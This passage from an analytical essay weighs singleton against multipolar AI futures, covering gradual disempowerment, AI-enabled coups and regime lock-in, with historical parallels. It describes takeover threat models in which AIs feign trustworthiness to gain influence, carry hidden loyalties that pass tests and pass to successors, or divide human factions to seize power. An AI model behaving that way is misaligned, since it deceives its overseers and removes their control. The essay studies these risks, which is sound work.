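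Competition has also produced much of what people value. Plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight, yet no single species has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, others do well by exploiting its weaknesses, which keeps many kinds alive. Kindness, loyalty and a sense of fairness probably evolved because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and anger at cheats helps sustain cooperation. Competing AIs might develop similar habits for similar reasons.

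Competition would lead AIs to cooperate only if they had roughly equal power, gained from trade, met repeatedly, and remembered who had cheated. An AI that could defeat all the others together would have no need to cooperate. Some features of AI could upset these conditions. Two AIs might merge instead of trading, or calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them instead of following a rule against it. But AIs that could inspect one another's workings might be almost unable to cheat.

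Even if cooperation evolves, it may not include people. Humans became kind to one another because they needed one another, and they have treated many weaker species badly. AIs with nothing to gain from humans could be honest and generous among themselves and still leave us out.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*What failure looks like* (Christiano 2019) describes two ways ordinary economic use of AI could go wrong. The first arises because trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to persuade people than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. AI will greatly widen this difference. Companies will pursue profit, police forces will pursue a public sense of security, and for a while people will correct the worst results by improving the measures. As the system grows more complex, they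 will need AI to make these corrections too, and that AI will also pursue something measurable. People would really be getting richer for part of this time, so most of them might never agree that things had gone wrong.

The second problem is that training may produce AIs that seek influence for its own sake. Such an AI would do well in training and testing, because good behaviour is the best way to gain influence while people can still remove the AI. Tests that reward seeming trustworthy would then favour the AIs that do it best. If enough of the economy came to depend on these AIs, a war or natural disaster could set off a chain of failures from which people could not recover.

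Carl Shulman objected in a comment that this account makes the outcome sound too gentle. He argued that by the time people have lost control, effective armies will be robotic, so force would still decide the outcome even if nobody had to use it.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) focuses on "robust agent-agnostic processes", which continue no matter who carries them out. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it matters little who is in front. The competitive pressure on companies to increase production is similar, because if one company refuses to automate, another takes its customers.

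In one of Critch's stories, technology companies sell AI "management assistants" that turn out to do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use them fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another because they can agree deals faster, and within a few years they have replaced nearly all their staff on generous terms. They sell people plenty of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what they are doing, and it is hard to sue them for harm when their customers are so well supplied. By the time people realise that the companies aren't serving their long-term interests, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

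Critch varies the story to show that the details don't matter much. Engineers may lose their jobs before managers do, or banks may automate instead of being bypassed. In a fast version, the decisive changes take little more than a year, and three automated organisations agree to divide the Earth between them. They keep the agreement, but humans are not party to it and die out anyway.

### The economy, culture and the state

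Kulveit and colleagues give the most developed account of gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems need people to work, spend, fight and pass on ideas, so they tend to fail if they treat people too badly. We hardly notice this second influence because we have never lived without it.

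| | Why it depends on people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and spend the wages | Companies produce mainly for other companies and for AIs |
| Culture | Ideas need human minds in order to spread | AIs create, choose and pass on ideas among themselves |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | AI profits pay for the state, and AI runs and defends it |

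The state may be the most important of the three, since it could otherwise protect people from the other two. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-funded government with "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources. Such states need little from their citizens and often give them little say. A government with automated police and soldiers would have even less to fear from the public, because it would no longer rely on officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

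Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that kills most of its followers tends to die out, which limits the damage it can do. AIs could keep such an ideology going without any human believers. They could also test millions of messages to find the most persuasive ones, leaving people little time to learn to resist them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may live better than ever but control a shrinking part of the world. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In the absolute case, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become unaffordable in a booming economy. The weak point in the argument that supporting people will be cheap is that growth can make computing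 and entertainment almost free without creating any more land.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on government to protect people from a harmful economy moves the problem from the economy to the government. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. Companies can also use their wealth to influence the government, as the tobacco industry did for decades. For this reason, they think it isn't enough for each AI to do what its user asks.

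### Why a slow takeoff may be the natural setting

A fast takeoff leaves little time for any of this. One project might win before most companies and governments had replaced their managers and officials with AI. Christiano says his story assumes fairly broad use of AI, which becomes less likely as takeoff gets faster. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects much the same problems to arise inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

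A slow takeoff gives thousands of companies and governments years to hand over one task after another to AIs, each time for a good reason. It also makes it more likely that several powers will remain, and competition between them is one of the main reasons to keep handing over tasks. Christiano expects that some states may slow this down, but that they will quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

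The extra time is still valuable. People could learn to recognise new forms of manipulation, and governments could watch for early signs of trouble. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI and how many major corporate decisions AIs make. But these measurements would help only if somebody could act on them without losing too much to rivals. A singleton would have no rivals, though its officials might also hand their work to AI until they lost control.

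### Whether aligned AIs, owners and voters could prevent it

Critch's story overlooks that shareholders want companies to make them better off, not to maximise production until the oxygen runs out. An AI manager that really served them would warn the board of this danger and help to negotiate with other companies to avoid it. The AIs in the story seem to be misaligned in the ordinary sense, since Critch writes that their true objectives are opaque products of training.

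Competition could weaken people's control even over well-aligned AIs. A board that fears its competitors might tell its AI to act too quickly for anyone to review its decisions, and the AI would be following instructions. Small errors could also build up. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserves 99.99% of what the owners wanted, only about 37% remains at the end. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors, but an AI that cared about its owners' wishes would try to. Warnings alone can't solve the coordination problem between competitors, though reliable commitments between AIs might.

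*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might increase their effective control by getting them more of what they want. The paper also argues that society may be able to deal with gradual problems as they appear. Sudden dangers, such as an AI takeover or a coup by a small group, don't allow this, so they deserve more attention now. This argument is persuasive for the early stages, when people can still reverse a decision, but less so once the companies and agencies that would have to change course no longer need anyone's consent.

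Jedlička (2026) makes a more sociological criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues describe plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would slow it down. The society they describe slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people react to what they expect to happen, as when depositors hear a rumour that a bank is failing and make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing their jobs or their influence could lead people to organise, vote for restrictions or refuse to use AI long before it could replace them. Jedlička therefore expects more reversals and turning points than a gradual decline allows.

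Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer mainly that economic and political pressures would wear resistance down. Jedlička is right that this needs more evidence than they give. But the criticism isn't altogether reassuring, because Jedlička also predicts major social conflict, and opposition in one country doesn't stop automation in another.

Existing property rights might also hold. Many aristocrats lost political power during industrialisation without becoming poor, because the law kept protecting their property and a growing economy made it more valuable. People who own shares in an AI economy could be in a similar position. But the aristocrats lived among human officials, judges and voters who had their own reasons to want secure property. If AIs fill most of those roles, the protection depends on whether they continue to respect rules made for people.

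Oil states suggest that timing matters. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it remained one, while many states that grew rich on oil before they had strong democratic institutions never developed them. Countries that secure voting rights, broad ownership and human control of the police before AI provides most of their income would probably have a better chance of keeping them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is more pessimistic and finds no good solution among those proposed so far. In a multipolar world, such protections would also have to leave a country able to compete with rivals that lack them, or be popular enough that the rivals adopt them too.

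## The argument against a singleton: one failure affects everyone

If a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Bostrom, who expects a singleton to form eventually, listed several processes that limit the damage a bad state can do when there are many states. A state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Technology from abroad may gradually reach it, and the sight of a more successful country can inspire reform or revolution. None of these processes would work against a bad singleton, because there would be no rival states, nowhere to emigrate, and no outside example to copy.

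A singleton could also do great harm by mistake. If one country adopts a farming policy that cuts harvests by a third, its people can see that their neighbours eat better. If a singleton imposes the policy everywhere, even honest officials may blame the weather, because there are no farms under a different policy to compare with.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* similarly argues that people can "vote with their feet" against a national government by emigrating, but not against a world government. It also argues that a world government would make voters' ignorance a bigger problem, because one voter among several billion has almost no chance of deciding an election and so has little reason to study the issues.

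Bostrom mentions two other drawbacks. Some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, and the resulting inefficiency might outweigh the gains from coordination. Creating a singleton by force could be very dangerous while its opponents still had significant power, although he adds that trying to prevent one could sometimes be dangerous too.

### Totalitarian rule and the problem of succession

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst kind of singleton, a totalitarian world government, in a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. In extracts on Econlib (2005), he asks whether the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were inherently short-lived or ended early by luck. If it was luck, future dictators could learn from their predecessors' mistakes and rule for much longer.

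Caplan thinks a totalitarian system outlives its leaders only if their successors believe in it as firmly as they did. Future leaders who see how people live in freer countries tend to lose that belief. The regime could isolate them, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals and its future leaders would have no freer countries to see. Caplan concludes that the main technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and that the main political danger is movement towards world government.

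He reported on Econlib (2008) that he saw a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He also warned that people who want a world government to deal with other catastrophic risks could be helping to create a greater risk.

Caplan's 5% combines the chance that a world government forms with the chance that it then becomes totalitarian and lasts. Only the second chance matters for judging whether a singleton is desirable, and it must be higher than 5%. If a world government had a 25% chance of forming in that period, his estimate would imply a 20% chance that such a government would become a lasting tyranny. He admits the figure is a guess, and it is about two decades old.

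*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks the problem somewhat lower than the most urgent ones because it requires several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world, either by conquest or by taking control of a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. These obstacles are somewhat reassuring in a world of many powers. Under a singleton, however, the world is already under one authority, and a would-be tyrant needs only to capture it.

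One reader of Caplan's extracts warned that officials already ignore constitutional limits, and would do so more readily under a world government because nobody could leave. Another replied that a world government would at least deprive a would-be despot of a foreign enemy, the usual excuse for emergency powers. That is a fair point, but a despot could also use enemies at home to justify those powers.

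### How AI could make a regime permanent

AI may solve the problem of succession. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that a regime could give its goals to AI systems and let them run the institutions that enforce those goals. These systems would not grow old, so the regime would not need to persuade an heir to keep its goals. As long as no outside power could interfere, the regime might pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

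Their argument relies partly on error correction. Human institutions drift because each generation understands its founders a little differently, but a computer can compare copies of a file and restore the damaged ones. Suppose a regime keeps eleven copies of its goals, each with a 1% chance of corruption in a given year, and restores any copy that disagrees with the majority. If the copies fail independently, the chance that most of them fail in the same year is less than one in a billion. Small errors would therefore not accumulate as they might in an organisation that never checks its decisions against its original purpose.

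Copying preserves everything in the original, including its mistakes. A regime would also need AI systems with good judgement as well as good memories, to apply its founders' wishes to situations they never imagined. Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control could also make a singleton perpetually stable, by preventing any internal challenge from forming.

Error correction could preserve a liberal constitution as well as a tyranny, so lock-in is not always bad. But lock-in makes the choice of goals extremely important, and a singleton might leave that choice to a few people. *The value of moral diversity* points out that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems among those who shape the future, and that this has a downside even if the people in charge mean well. They may reflect less carefully if nobody with different values challenges them.

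They also lose opportunities for moral trade, in which people with different values each give way on what matters less to them. One group may care most about ending animal suffering and another about preserving ancient cities. If each controls half the world's budget and land, both can get most of what they want by agreeing to end factory farming and leave the cities alone. If only the first group has power, it has no particular reason to protect the cities.

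### Ten AIs instead of one

The ruler might also be an AI that nobody controls. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, whose Lag-Attack-Defense model predicts when the first power-seeking AI can disable its rivals, also ask whether people should want it to. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the ruler is aligned, but if a large population of superintelligent AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned.

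Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that the large population is safer. A critical mass of aligned AIs might protect people even if most AIs are misaligned, and people might keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics. But people would need something to offer the coalition, and in a world of superintelligent AIs, it would probably have to come from the aligned ones.

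Whether ten AIs are safer than one depends on how many have to be aligned and whether they fail for the same reasons. If each has a 10% chance of being aligned and they fail independently, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. But if they all share one flaw, for instance because their developers used the same faulty training method, the chance is only 10%, the same as for a single AI. If shared and independent flaws are equally likely, the chance is about 38%.

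| Chance that each AI is aligned | What people need in order to be safe | One AI in control | Ten independent AIs | Ten AIs that share every flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | At least one aligned AI | 10% | 65% | 10% |
| 10% | At least three aligned AIs | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| 90% | No misaligned AIs | 90% | 35% | 90% |

The second row shows that more AIs can make people less safe even if no single AI can destroy the world. If it takes three aligned AIs to hold off the other seven, ten independent AIs are slightly worse than one. Adding more AIs makes the outcome more certain, whether it is good or bad. Among a hundred independent AIs, the chance that at least five are aligned is about 98%, but the chance that at least twenty are aligned is only 0.2%. The law of large numbers, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein invoke, therefore helps people only if the share needed for safety is below 10%.

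In the last row, each AI is much more likely to be aligned, but any misaligned AI can destroy everything, perhaps by releasing an engineered disease that nobody can stop. Each of the ten would have to be about 99% safe for the group to be as safe as one AI that is 90% safe. Shared flaws are now an advantage, because ten AIs that succeed or fail together are no riskier than one.

So independence is valuable if a few aligned AIs can protect everyone, and harmful if one misaligned AI can kill everyone. Which is true depends mainly on the offence-defence balance. If attack is far easier than defence, having many AIs is dangerous unless nearly all are aligned. If defence is easier, even a minority of aligned AIs may be able to keep people safe.

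Which outcome is better in the thought experiment also depends on how people value resources. If ten AIs divide the world's resources equally and each has a 10% chance of being aligned, aligned AIs will control a tenth of the resources on average. A single AI with a 10% chance of being aligned gives the same average, but either all of the resources are under aligned control or none are. Anyone who cares mostly about survival should prefer the ten AIs, since a tenth of a superintelligent economy could support everyone very comfortably. Someone who thinks ten times the resources would do ten times as much good has no reason to prefer either.

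Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that lasting conflict between AIs could reverse their conclusion. People might die as bystanders in a war that the AIs fought for other reasons. If having ten AIs gave people a 65% chance of being safe at first, but then carried a 1% risk of ruinous war every year, people's chance of surviving would fall below 10% after about 186 years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore concede that it might be safer to take the risk once and hope that a single AI is aligned.

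### How a small group could seize power

A singleton under human control may be no safer. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how one person or a small group could take over an established democracy by using AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. Even dictators depend on people who can refuse to obey, and AI could remove that dependence.

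The first risk is AI that is loyal to an institution's leader. A head of state might insist that military AI systems put the leader's commands first, even if the law forbids it. Armed forces would normally be cautious about replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons, but fear of falling behind a rival could lead them to do it without adequate safeguards. The leader could then order a coup that human soldiers would have refused to carry out. Loyal AI in the civil service could help a leader take power more slowly, through surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents. Strikes would hardly matter once AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could replace the people who had supported the coup.

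AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with loyal AI could tell it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal too. Those systems would behave lawfully in every test, and customers, including the armed forces, would install them. They would also help design their successors and could pass on the loyalty, so an entire AI workforce could descend from one compromised system.

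The last route, which requires no special loyalty, is for a few senior people in a company or government to have sole access to the most capable AI. They might use its advice on strategy and its skill at persuasion and hacking to increase their power until they could stage a coup.

These routes could give a small group control of one country, which would still leave the world multipolar. But in a post also called *AI-enabled coups* (2025), the same researchers suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the United States, or whichever country led in AI, and expand from there.

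Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Hadshar described one such path to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the most generous benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, but a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable models with several other parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Whether buying from several providers is safer depends on the same questions as whether having more AIs is. If a government buys military AI from three providers, and each has a 10% chance of containing a secret loyalty, there is a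 27% chance that at least one is compromised, but only a 3% chance that two or more are. Three providers are therefore safer than one if any two can stop the third, but more dangerous if a single compromised fleet can take over the government before the others react.

### Whether rulers can do without people

The political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, doubts that AI will free rulers from their dependence on others. He and the security expert Bruce Schneier agree that autocrats are tempted to use it for this purpose. Autocrats have usually chosen loyal subordinates over capable ones, because a capable general is also the person best placed to mount a coup, and this has led to bad government. AI could watch officials more closely or replace them. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged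 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

But engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the AI. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians", after the guards who came to choose Rome's emperors. They can delay a warning or adjust which threats the system flags, and the ruler can't tell whether they are doing it. When technology workers began leaving Russia in 2022, the government gave them deferments from conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes.

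Most autocracies also have to rent advanced AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the large data centre central to the United Arab Emirates' AI plans. In June 2026, an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut the models off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on June 30. So in a world with several powers, a government that relies on foreign AI has to consider how its supplier's government will react.

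A singleton would have no rival states and therefore no foreign suppliers, so this protection would disappear. Its engineers might still be able to resist, but only until AI could maintain and retrain itself. Gunitsky doesn't expect that for the foreseeable future, though he spoke to a prominent AI researcher who was convinced it would happen soon. Dependence on engineers is also a weak safeguard against a coup staged by the engineers themselves or the executives who employ them.

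### The 23% estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), written for Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

Heads of government account for most of that figure. In the two likeliest scenarios, an autocratic country pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy teams up with one of the top AI companies. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, because the company's own government could notice it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

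*AI researchers don't understand the state* gives a similar reason to doubt that a company could win outright. To stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, a company would have to gain control over every government on Earth, and governments are unlikely to allow that. This is a good objection to plans that assume governments won't intervene. It is weaker against secret loyalties, because a government can't resist a takeover by AI systems it still believes are loyal to it.

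The 23% is a personal judgement by nonplus, who combined intuitive estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed intuitive estimates. The resulting ranges are wide. Such a model can show whether someone's guesses are consistent, but it can't correct a bias they all share.

The estimate is also not quite a forecast of a bad singleton, because twenty people could control the future as leaders of several rival states, and a small group could conceivably govern well or give up its power. The estimate also depends on the two assumptions. If there were a 50% chance that both were true, this scenario would contribute between 11 and 12 percentage points to the overall risk.

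### Why better alignment can make misuse easier

Successful alignment could make some kinds of takeover easier. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that reliable AI would give immense power to those who control it by gradually removing their need for other people. A general planning a coup with unreliable AI must worry that the robots will malfunction or seize power for themselves, but alignment in the narrow sense of obedience removes both worries.

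Davidson and colleagues describe AI takeover and AI-enabled coups as nearly the same threat. In both, superhuman AI seizes power, either for itself if it is misaligned or for a small group that controls it. They add that rule by one person might be even worse than rule by a misaligned AI.

Even so, it would take quite extreme assumptions to make alignment undesirable. Suppose superintelligence is certain to arrive, and that it takes over whenever alignment fails. If alignment succeeds, suppose a small group takes control 23% of the time. Raising the chance of successful alignment from 50% to 80% then has these effects:

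| Chance that alignment succeeds | AI takes over | A small group takes control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 11.5% | 61.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The risk of rule by a small group rises by about seven percentage points, but the risk of AI takeover falls by thirty. Better alignment would do more harm than good in this example only if rule by a small group were more than about four times as bad as an AI takeover.

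One way to reduce the tension is to build AI that refuses to help anyone seize power illegally. Such AI would preserve some of the protection that comes from soldiers who won't fire on a crowd. But an AI that may disobey its owner could also do so when the owner is right, perhaps by resisting correction of its mistaken beliefs about what is legal. The safeguard would be most useful if developers could check that it worked and hadn't been removed for a favoured customer.

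Misalignment and coups also call for different policies on how many people should have powerful AI. Someone who worries mainly about misalignment may want a few careful developers under strict control, while someone who worries mainly about coups may want many developers and widespread access. Carrying out either policy thoroughly can make the other danger worse.

### The case for many AIs

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) argues for widespread access to powerful AI. In what he calls the Singleton world, safety depends on one extremely powerful AI and on its builders being both trustworthy and first to finish. In the Plural world, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from people's ability to check one another and recover from failures.

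Naam expects the Plural world to have accidents, malicious use and unintended side effects, as the worlds created by the printing press, the internet and mobile phones did. But he thinks those technologies and the overwhelming majority of others have improved life overall. He considers the concentration of power a worse danger, since it caused some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century. In his view, more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments with unproven assumptions. He therefore thinks that people who consider AI too dangerous for a plural world should have to produce extremely strong evidence.

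One of Naam's readers replied that more AI models also mean more possibilities for disaster, and asked him to imagine "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". Naam's comparison with earlier technologies assumes that AI's dangers will be similar to theirs. Misuse of a printing press harms people over months or years, and others can respond with presses of their own, but no one can defend against an engineered disease by releasing another one. Widespread access to AI would still help with vaccines and early detection, but only if they worked fast enough.

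It is also unclear why only one side should bear the burden of proof. Concentrated power has a terrible record, but no one has lived in a world where almost everyone can use superintelligence. Naam's argument is most convincing for uses of AI that can't cause a catastrophe before others have time to respond, which include most ordinary uses.

### Limited singletons and local tyrannies

Naam describes only one kind of singleton, in which everything depends on the design of a single AI. Bostrom's concept also includes democratic and limited singletons. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that every singleton would be rigid, unimaginative and eager to expand its powers, as large human bureaucracies often are. He also suggests that a good singleton could maintain a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger of stagnation.

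A singleton could restore several of the protections it removes by letting its regions choose their own laws and guaranteeing everyone's right to move between them. People could then leave a badly run region, and successful policies could spread. This guarantee might even protect people better than today's system of separate states, since many states make it hard to leave and most make it hard to enter. However, these protections would work only against bad regional governments. If the singleton itself decided to close the borders between regions or abolish their laws, nobody could stop it.

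A world with many powers doesn't guarantee freedom either. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, almost six billion people, roughly three-quarters of humanity, live in countries without free and fair elections, although no country produces more than a quarter of world output. AI that could help someone take over the world could more easily help them take over one country, so a future with a hundred powers might contain dozens of AI-enabled dictatorships.

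Suppose a singleton would have a 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and so would each of ten equally populous powers, independently of the others. On average, a fifth of humanity lives under tyranny in both cases. But the chance that nobody is free is about one in ten million with ten powers, compared with one in five under a singleton. The drawback of having ten powers is an 89% chance that at least one becomes a tyranny. Even so, some people would almost certainly be free, and they might be able to help the others.

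How much free countries could help people living under a dictatorship depends on the offence-defence balance. Strong defence protects people from a single misaligned AI and stops one power from conquering the rest, but it also protects each dictator from intervention. Automated border guards could prevent emigration, and AI could filter out news of life elsewhere. Free countries could then apply pressure only through trade, by refusing to sell the dictatorship the advanced AI it needed. This would work until the dictatorship could build its own or buy from another seller.

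## What history shows about rival states and dominant powers

No one has ever ruled the whole world, so history contains no singleton. The closest cases are empires and states that were far ahead of their neighbours, and all of them had outsiders they couldn't control. They are still evidence of what happened when one power got a large lead, and of the harm rivalry did when no power had one.

### The Spanish conquests

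Hernán Cortés set out from Cuba for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, which had about 250,000 people. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's 168 men ambushed the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had an army of about forty thousand nearby, and executed him in 1533. They then formed alliances with local peoples and took Cuzco the same year, as Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* recounts.

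Cortés needed reinforcements to defeat the Aztecs, contrary to a claim in the discussion under Katja Grace's reading-group post. One participant there had offered these conquests as examples of decisive strategic advantage because a few hundred men had twice beaten an empire without reinforcements. *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) describes how the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520, killing between 400 and 600 of his men. At least ten more ships then arrived with men, horses and weapons. Before the final siege he counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 other foot soldiers. New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* puts his native allies at 80,000, which would be nearly ninety for every Spaniard.

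Historians disagree about why the Aztec Empire fell. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books that emphasise alliances over technology and disease. One of them treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought the Spaniards for about twenty days before joining them. In Learn's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, the archaeologist David Carballo suggests that the Tlaxcalans saw the Spaniards as one more force that could help them achieve their own goals.

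Townsend thinks technology explains why the allies stayed. Aztec archers could shoot six times as fast as Spanish gunners, but their arrows rarely got through metal armour. After a defeat in which the Aztecs captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards, many allies left. In Cortés's account, they came back once another ship had brought powder and crossbows. This explanation fits fairly well with the one based on hatred of the Aztecs, since that hatred made an alliance with the Spanish attractive and Spanish weapons made the alliance look likely to win.

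Smallpox also helped the Spaniards. It killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac, and an earlier epidemic in Peru probably killed Atahualpa's father and so led to a civil war. If disease had killed nine-tenths of Tenochtitlan's people, the survivors would still have outnumbered the Spaniards by more than 25 to one, but they might have had no working army or government, so we can't judge how much disease mattered from numbers alone. In tropical Africa, where disease killed Europeans instead, they held little more than coastal posts until the nineteenth century.

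The conquests suggest that a leader can prevail without being stronger than everyone else combined if it can turn its rivals against one another. Kokotajlo argued in the discussion under Grace's post that an AI could do the same. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. A world of many powers gives both a would-be conqueror and its opponents more potential allies. The Tlaxcalans kept some autonomy under Spanish rule, but they had helped create a power they could no longer resist.

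### Britain's industrial lead

Britain had a large industrial lead over the rest of the world but did not come to rule it. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from about 2% in 1750 to 23% in 1880. Around 1860, Britain had roughly 2% of the world's people and produced about half of its coal and iron.

This was enough to defeat much larger societies that had not industrialised. In the First Opium War of 1839–1842, British steamships and artillery forced China to give up Hong Kong and open five ports to trade. Britain's lead over China was much longer than the thirty years that Kokotajlo guessed would be decisive, yet Britain made no attempt to govern the country. Trade gave British merchants most of what they wanted at a small fraction of the cost of governing.

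How far Britain dominated the world depends partly on how one defines dominance. The historians John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson argued in 1953 that Britain had an "informal empire" of trade and political pressure, far larger than its colonies. D. C. M. Platt replied that British governments rarely tried to control the countries where British investors did business.

Britain's advantage over its industrial neighbours didn't last. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, but people and designs got out anyway. Samuel Slater, for example, left for America in 1789 having memorized how English cotton machinery worked. By 1913 Germany made more than twice as much steel as Britain, and the United States about four times as much. Britain had a long head start, but its economy never grew fast enough to make its rivals irrelevant before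 they copied it.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. Some people wanted it to use this advantage while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would destroy any unfriendly state's ability to make atomic weapons. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately urged the Americans to threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviets withdrew from Berlin and eastern Germany. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy. Scholars still dispute whether he favoured going to war if the threat failed.

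*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary by a contributor to the AI 2027 scenario, says that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike the Soviet Union in 1947, and calls his reasoning sound but the act psychotic. It predicts that superintelligence will create the same temptation. Von Neumann's most famous remark in favour of an immediate attack, however, probably dates from 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended.

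The United States held back partly because it probably couldn't have won quickly. It had about 13 atomic bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce industrial capacity by 30–40%. The committee did not expect the attack to force a surrender or stop Soviet troops from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people, ten times as many, in the war it had just won.

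Historians give different weight to moral restraint. Nina Tannenwald emphasises a growing revulsion against nuclear weapons, which President Truman shared. Marc Trachtenberg found that officials and officers took the idea of preventive war more seriously than earlier accounts had suggested. American leaders also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

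The American nuclear monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from supporting a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia or blockading Berlin in 1948. The advantage was arguably not decisive until the stockpile had grown, and by then the monopoly was nearly over. So this case is only weak evidence that a leader with a decisive advantage would refrain from using it. An AI developer might not face a similar shortage of weapons, because software can be copied in minutes, and its AI might not share the caution of American leaders. One of Grace's readers thought the United States would have refused a gamble with equal chances of world dominance and destruction, whereas an AI that cared enough about the distant future might accept it.

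### Divided Europe and unified China

The main historical argument for having many powers comes from Europe. In *Escape from Rome*, the historian Scheidel points out that Rome ruled more than 80% of Europe's people, while no later power ruled more than about 20%. He considers the permanent absence of such an empire after Rome fell the most important precondition for modern economic growth. Rulers who feared their neighbours needed money and new weapons, so they had to bargain with nobles, cities and merchants. This bargaining helped parliaments and public debt develop.

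Europe's political division also protected new ideas. The economist Koyama notes in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (2021) that thinkers could escape persecution by moving abroad, and that conservative governments couldn't coordinate to suppress them. China's rulers, by contrast, could stop a project everywhere. The Ming court sent huge fleets across the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century, then ended the voyages when its preferences changed. When the king of Portugal wouldn't pay for Columbus's expedition, Columbus could go to Spain.

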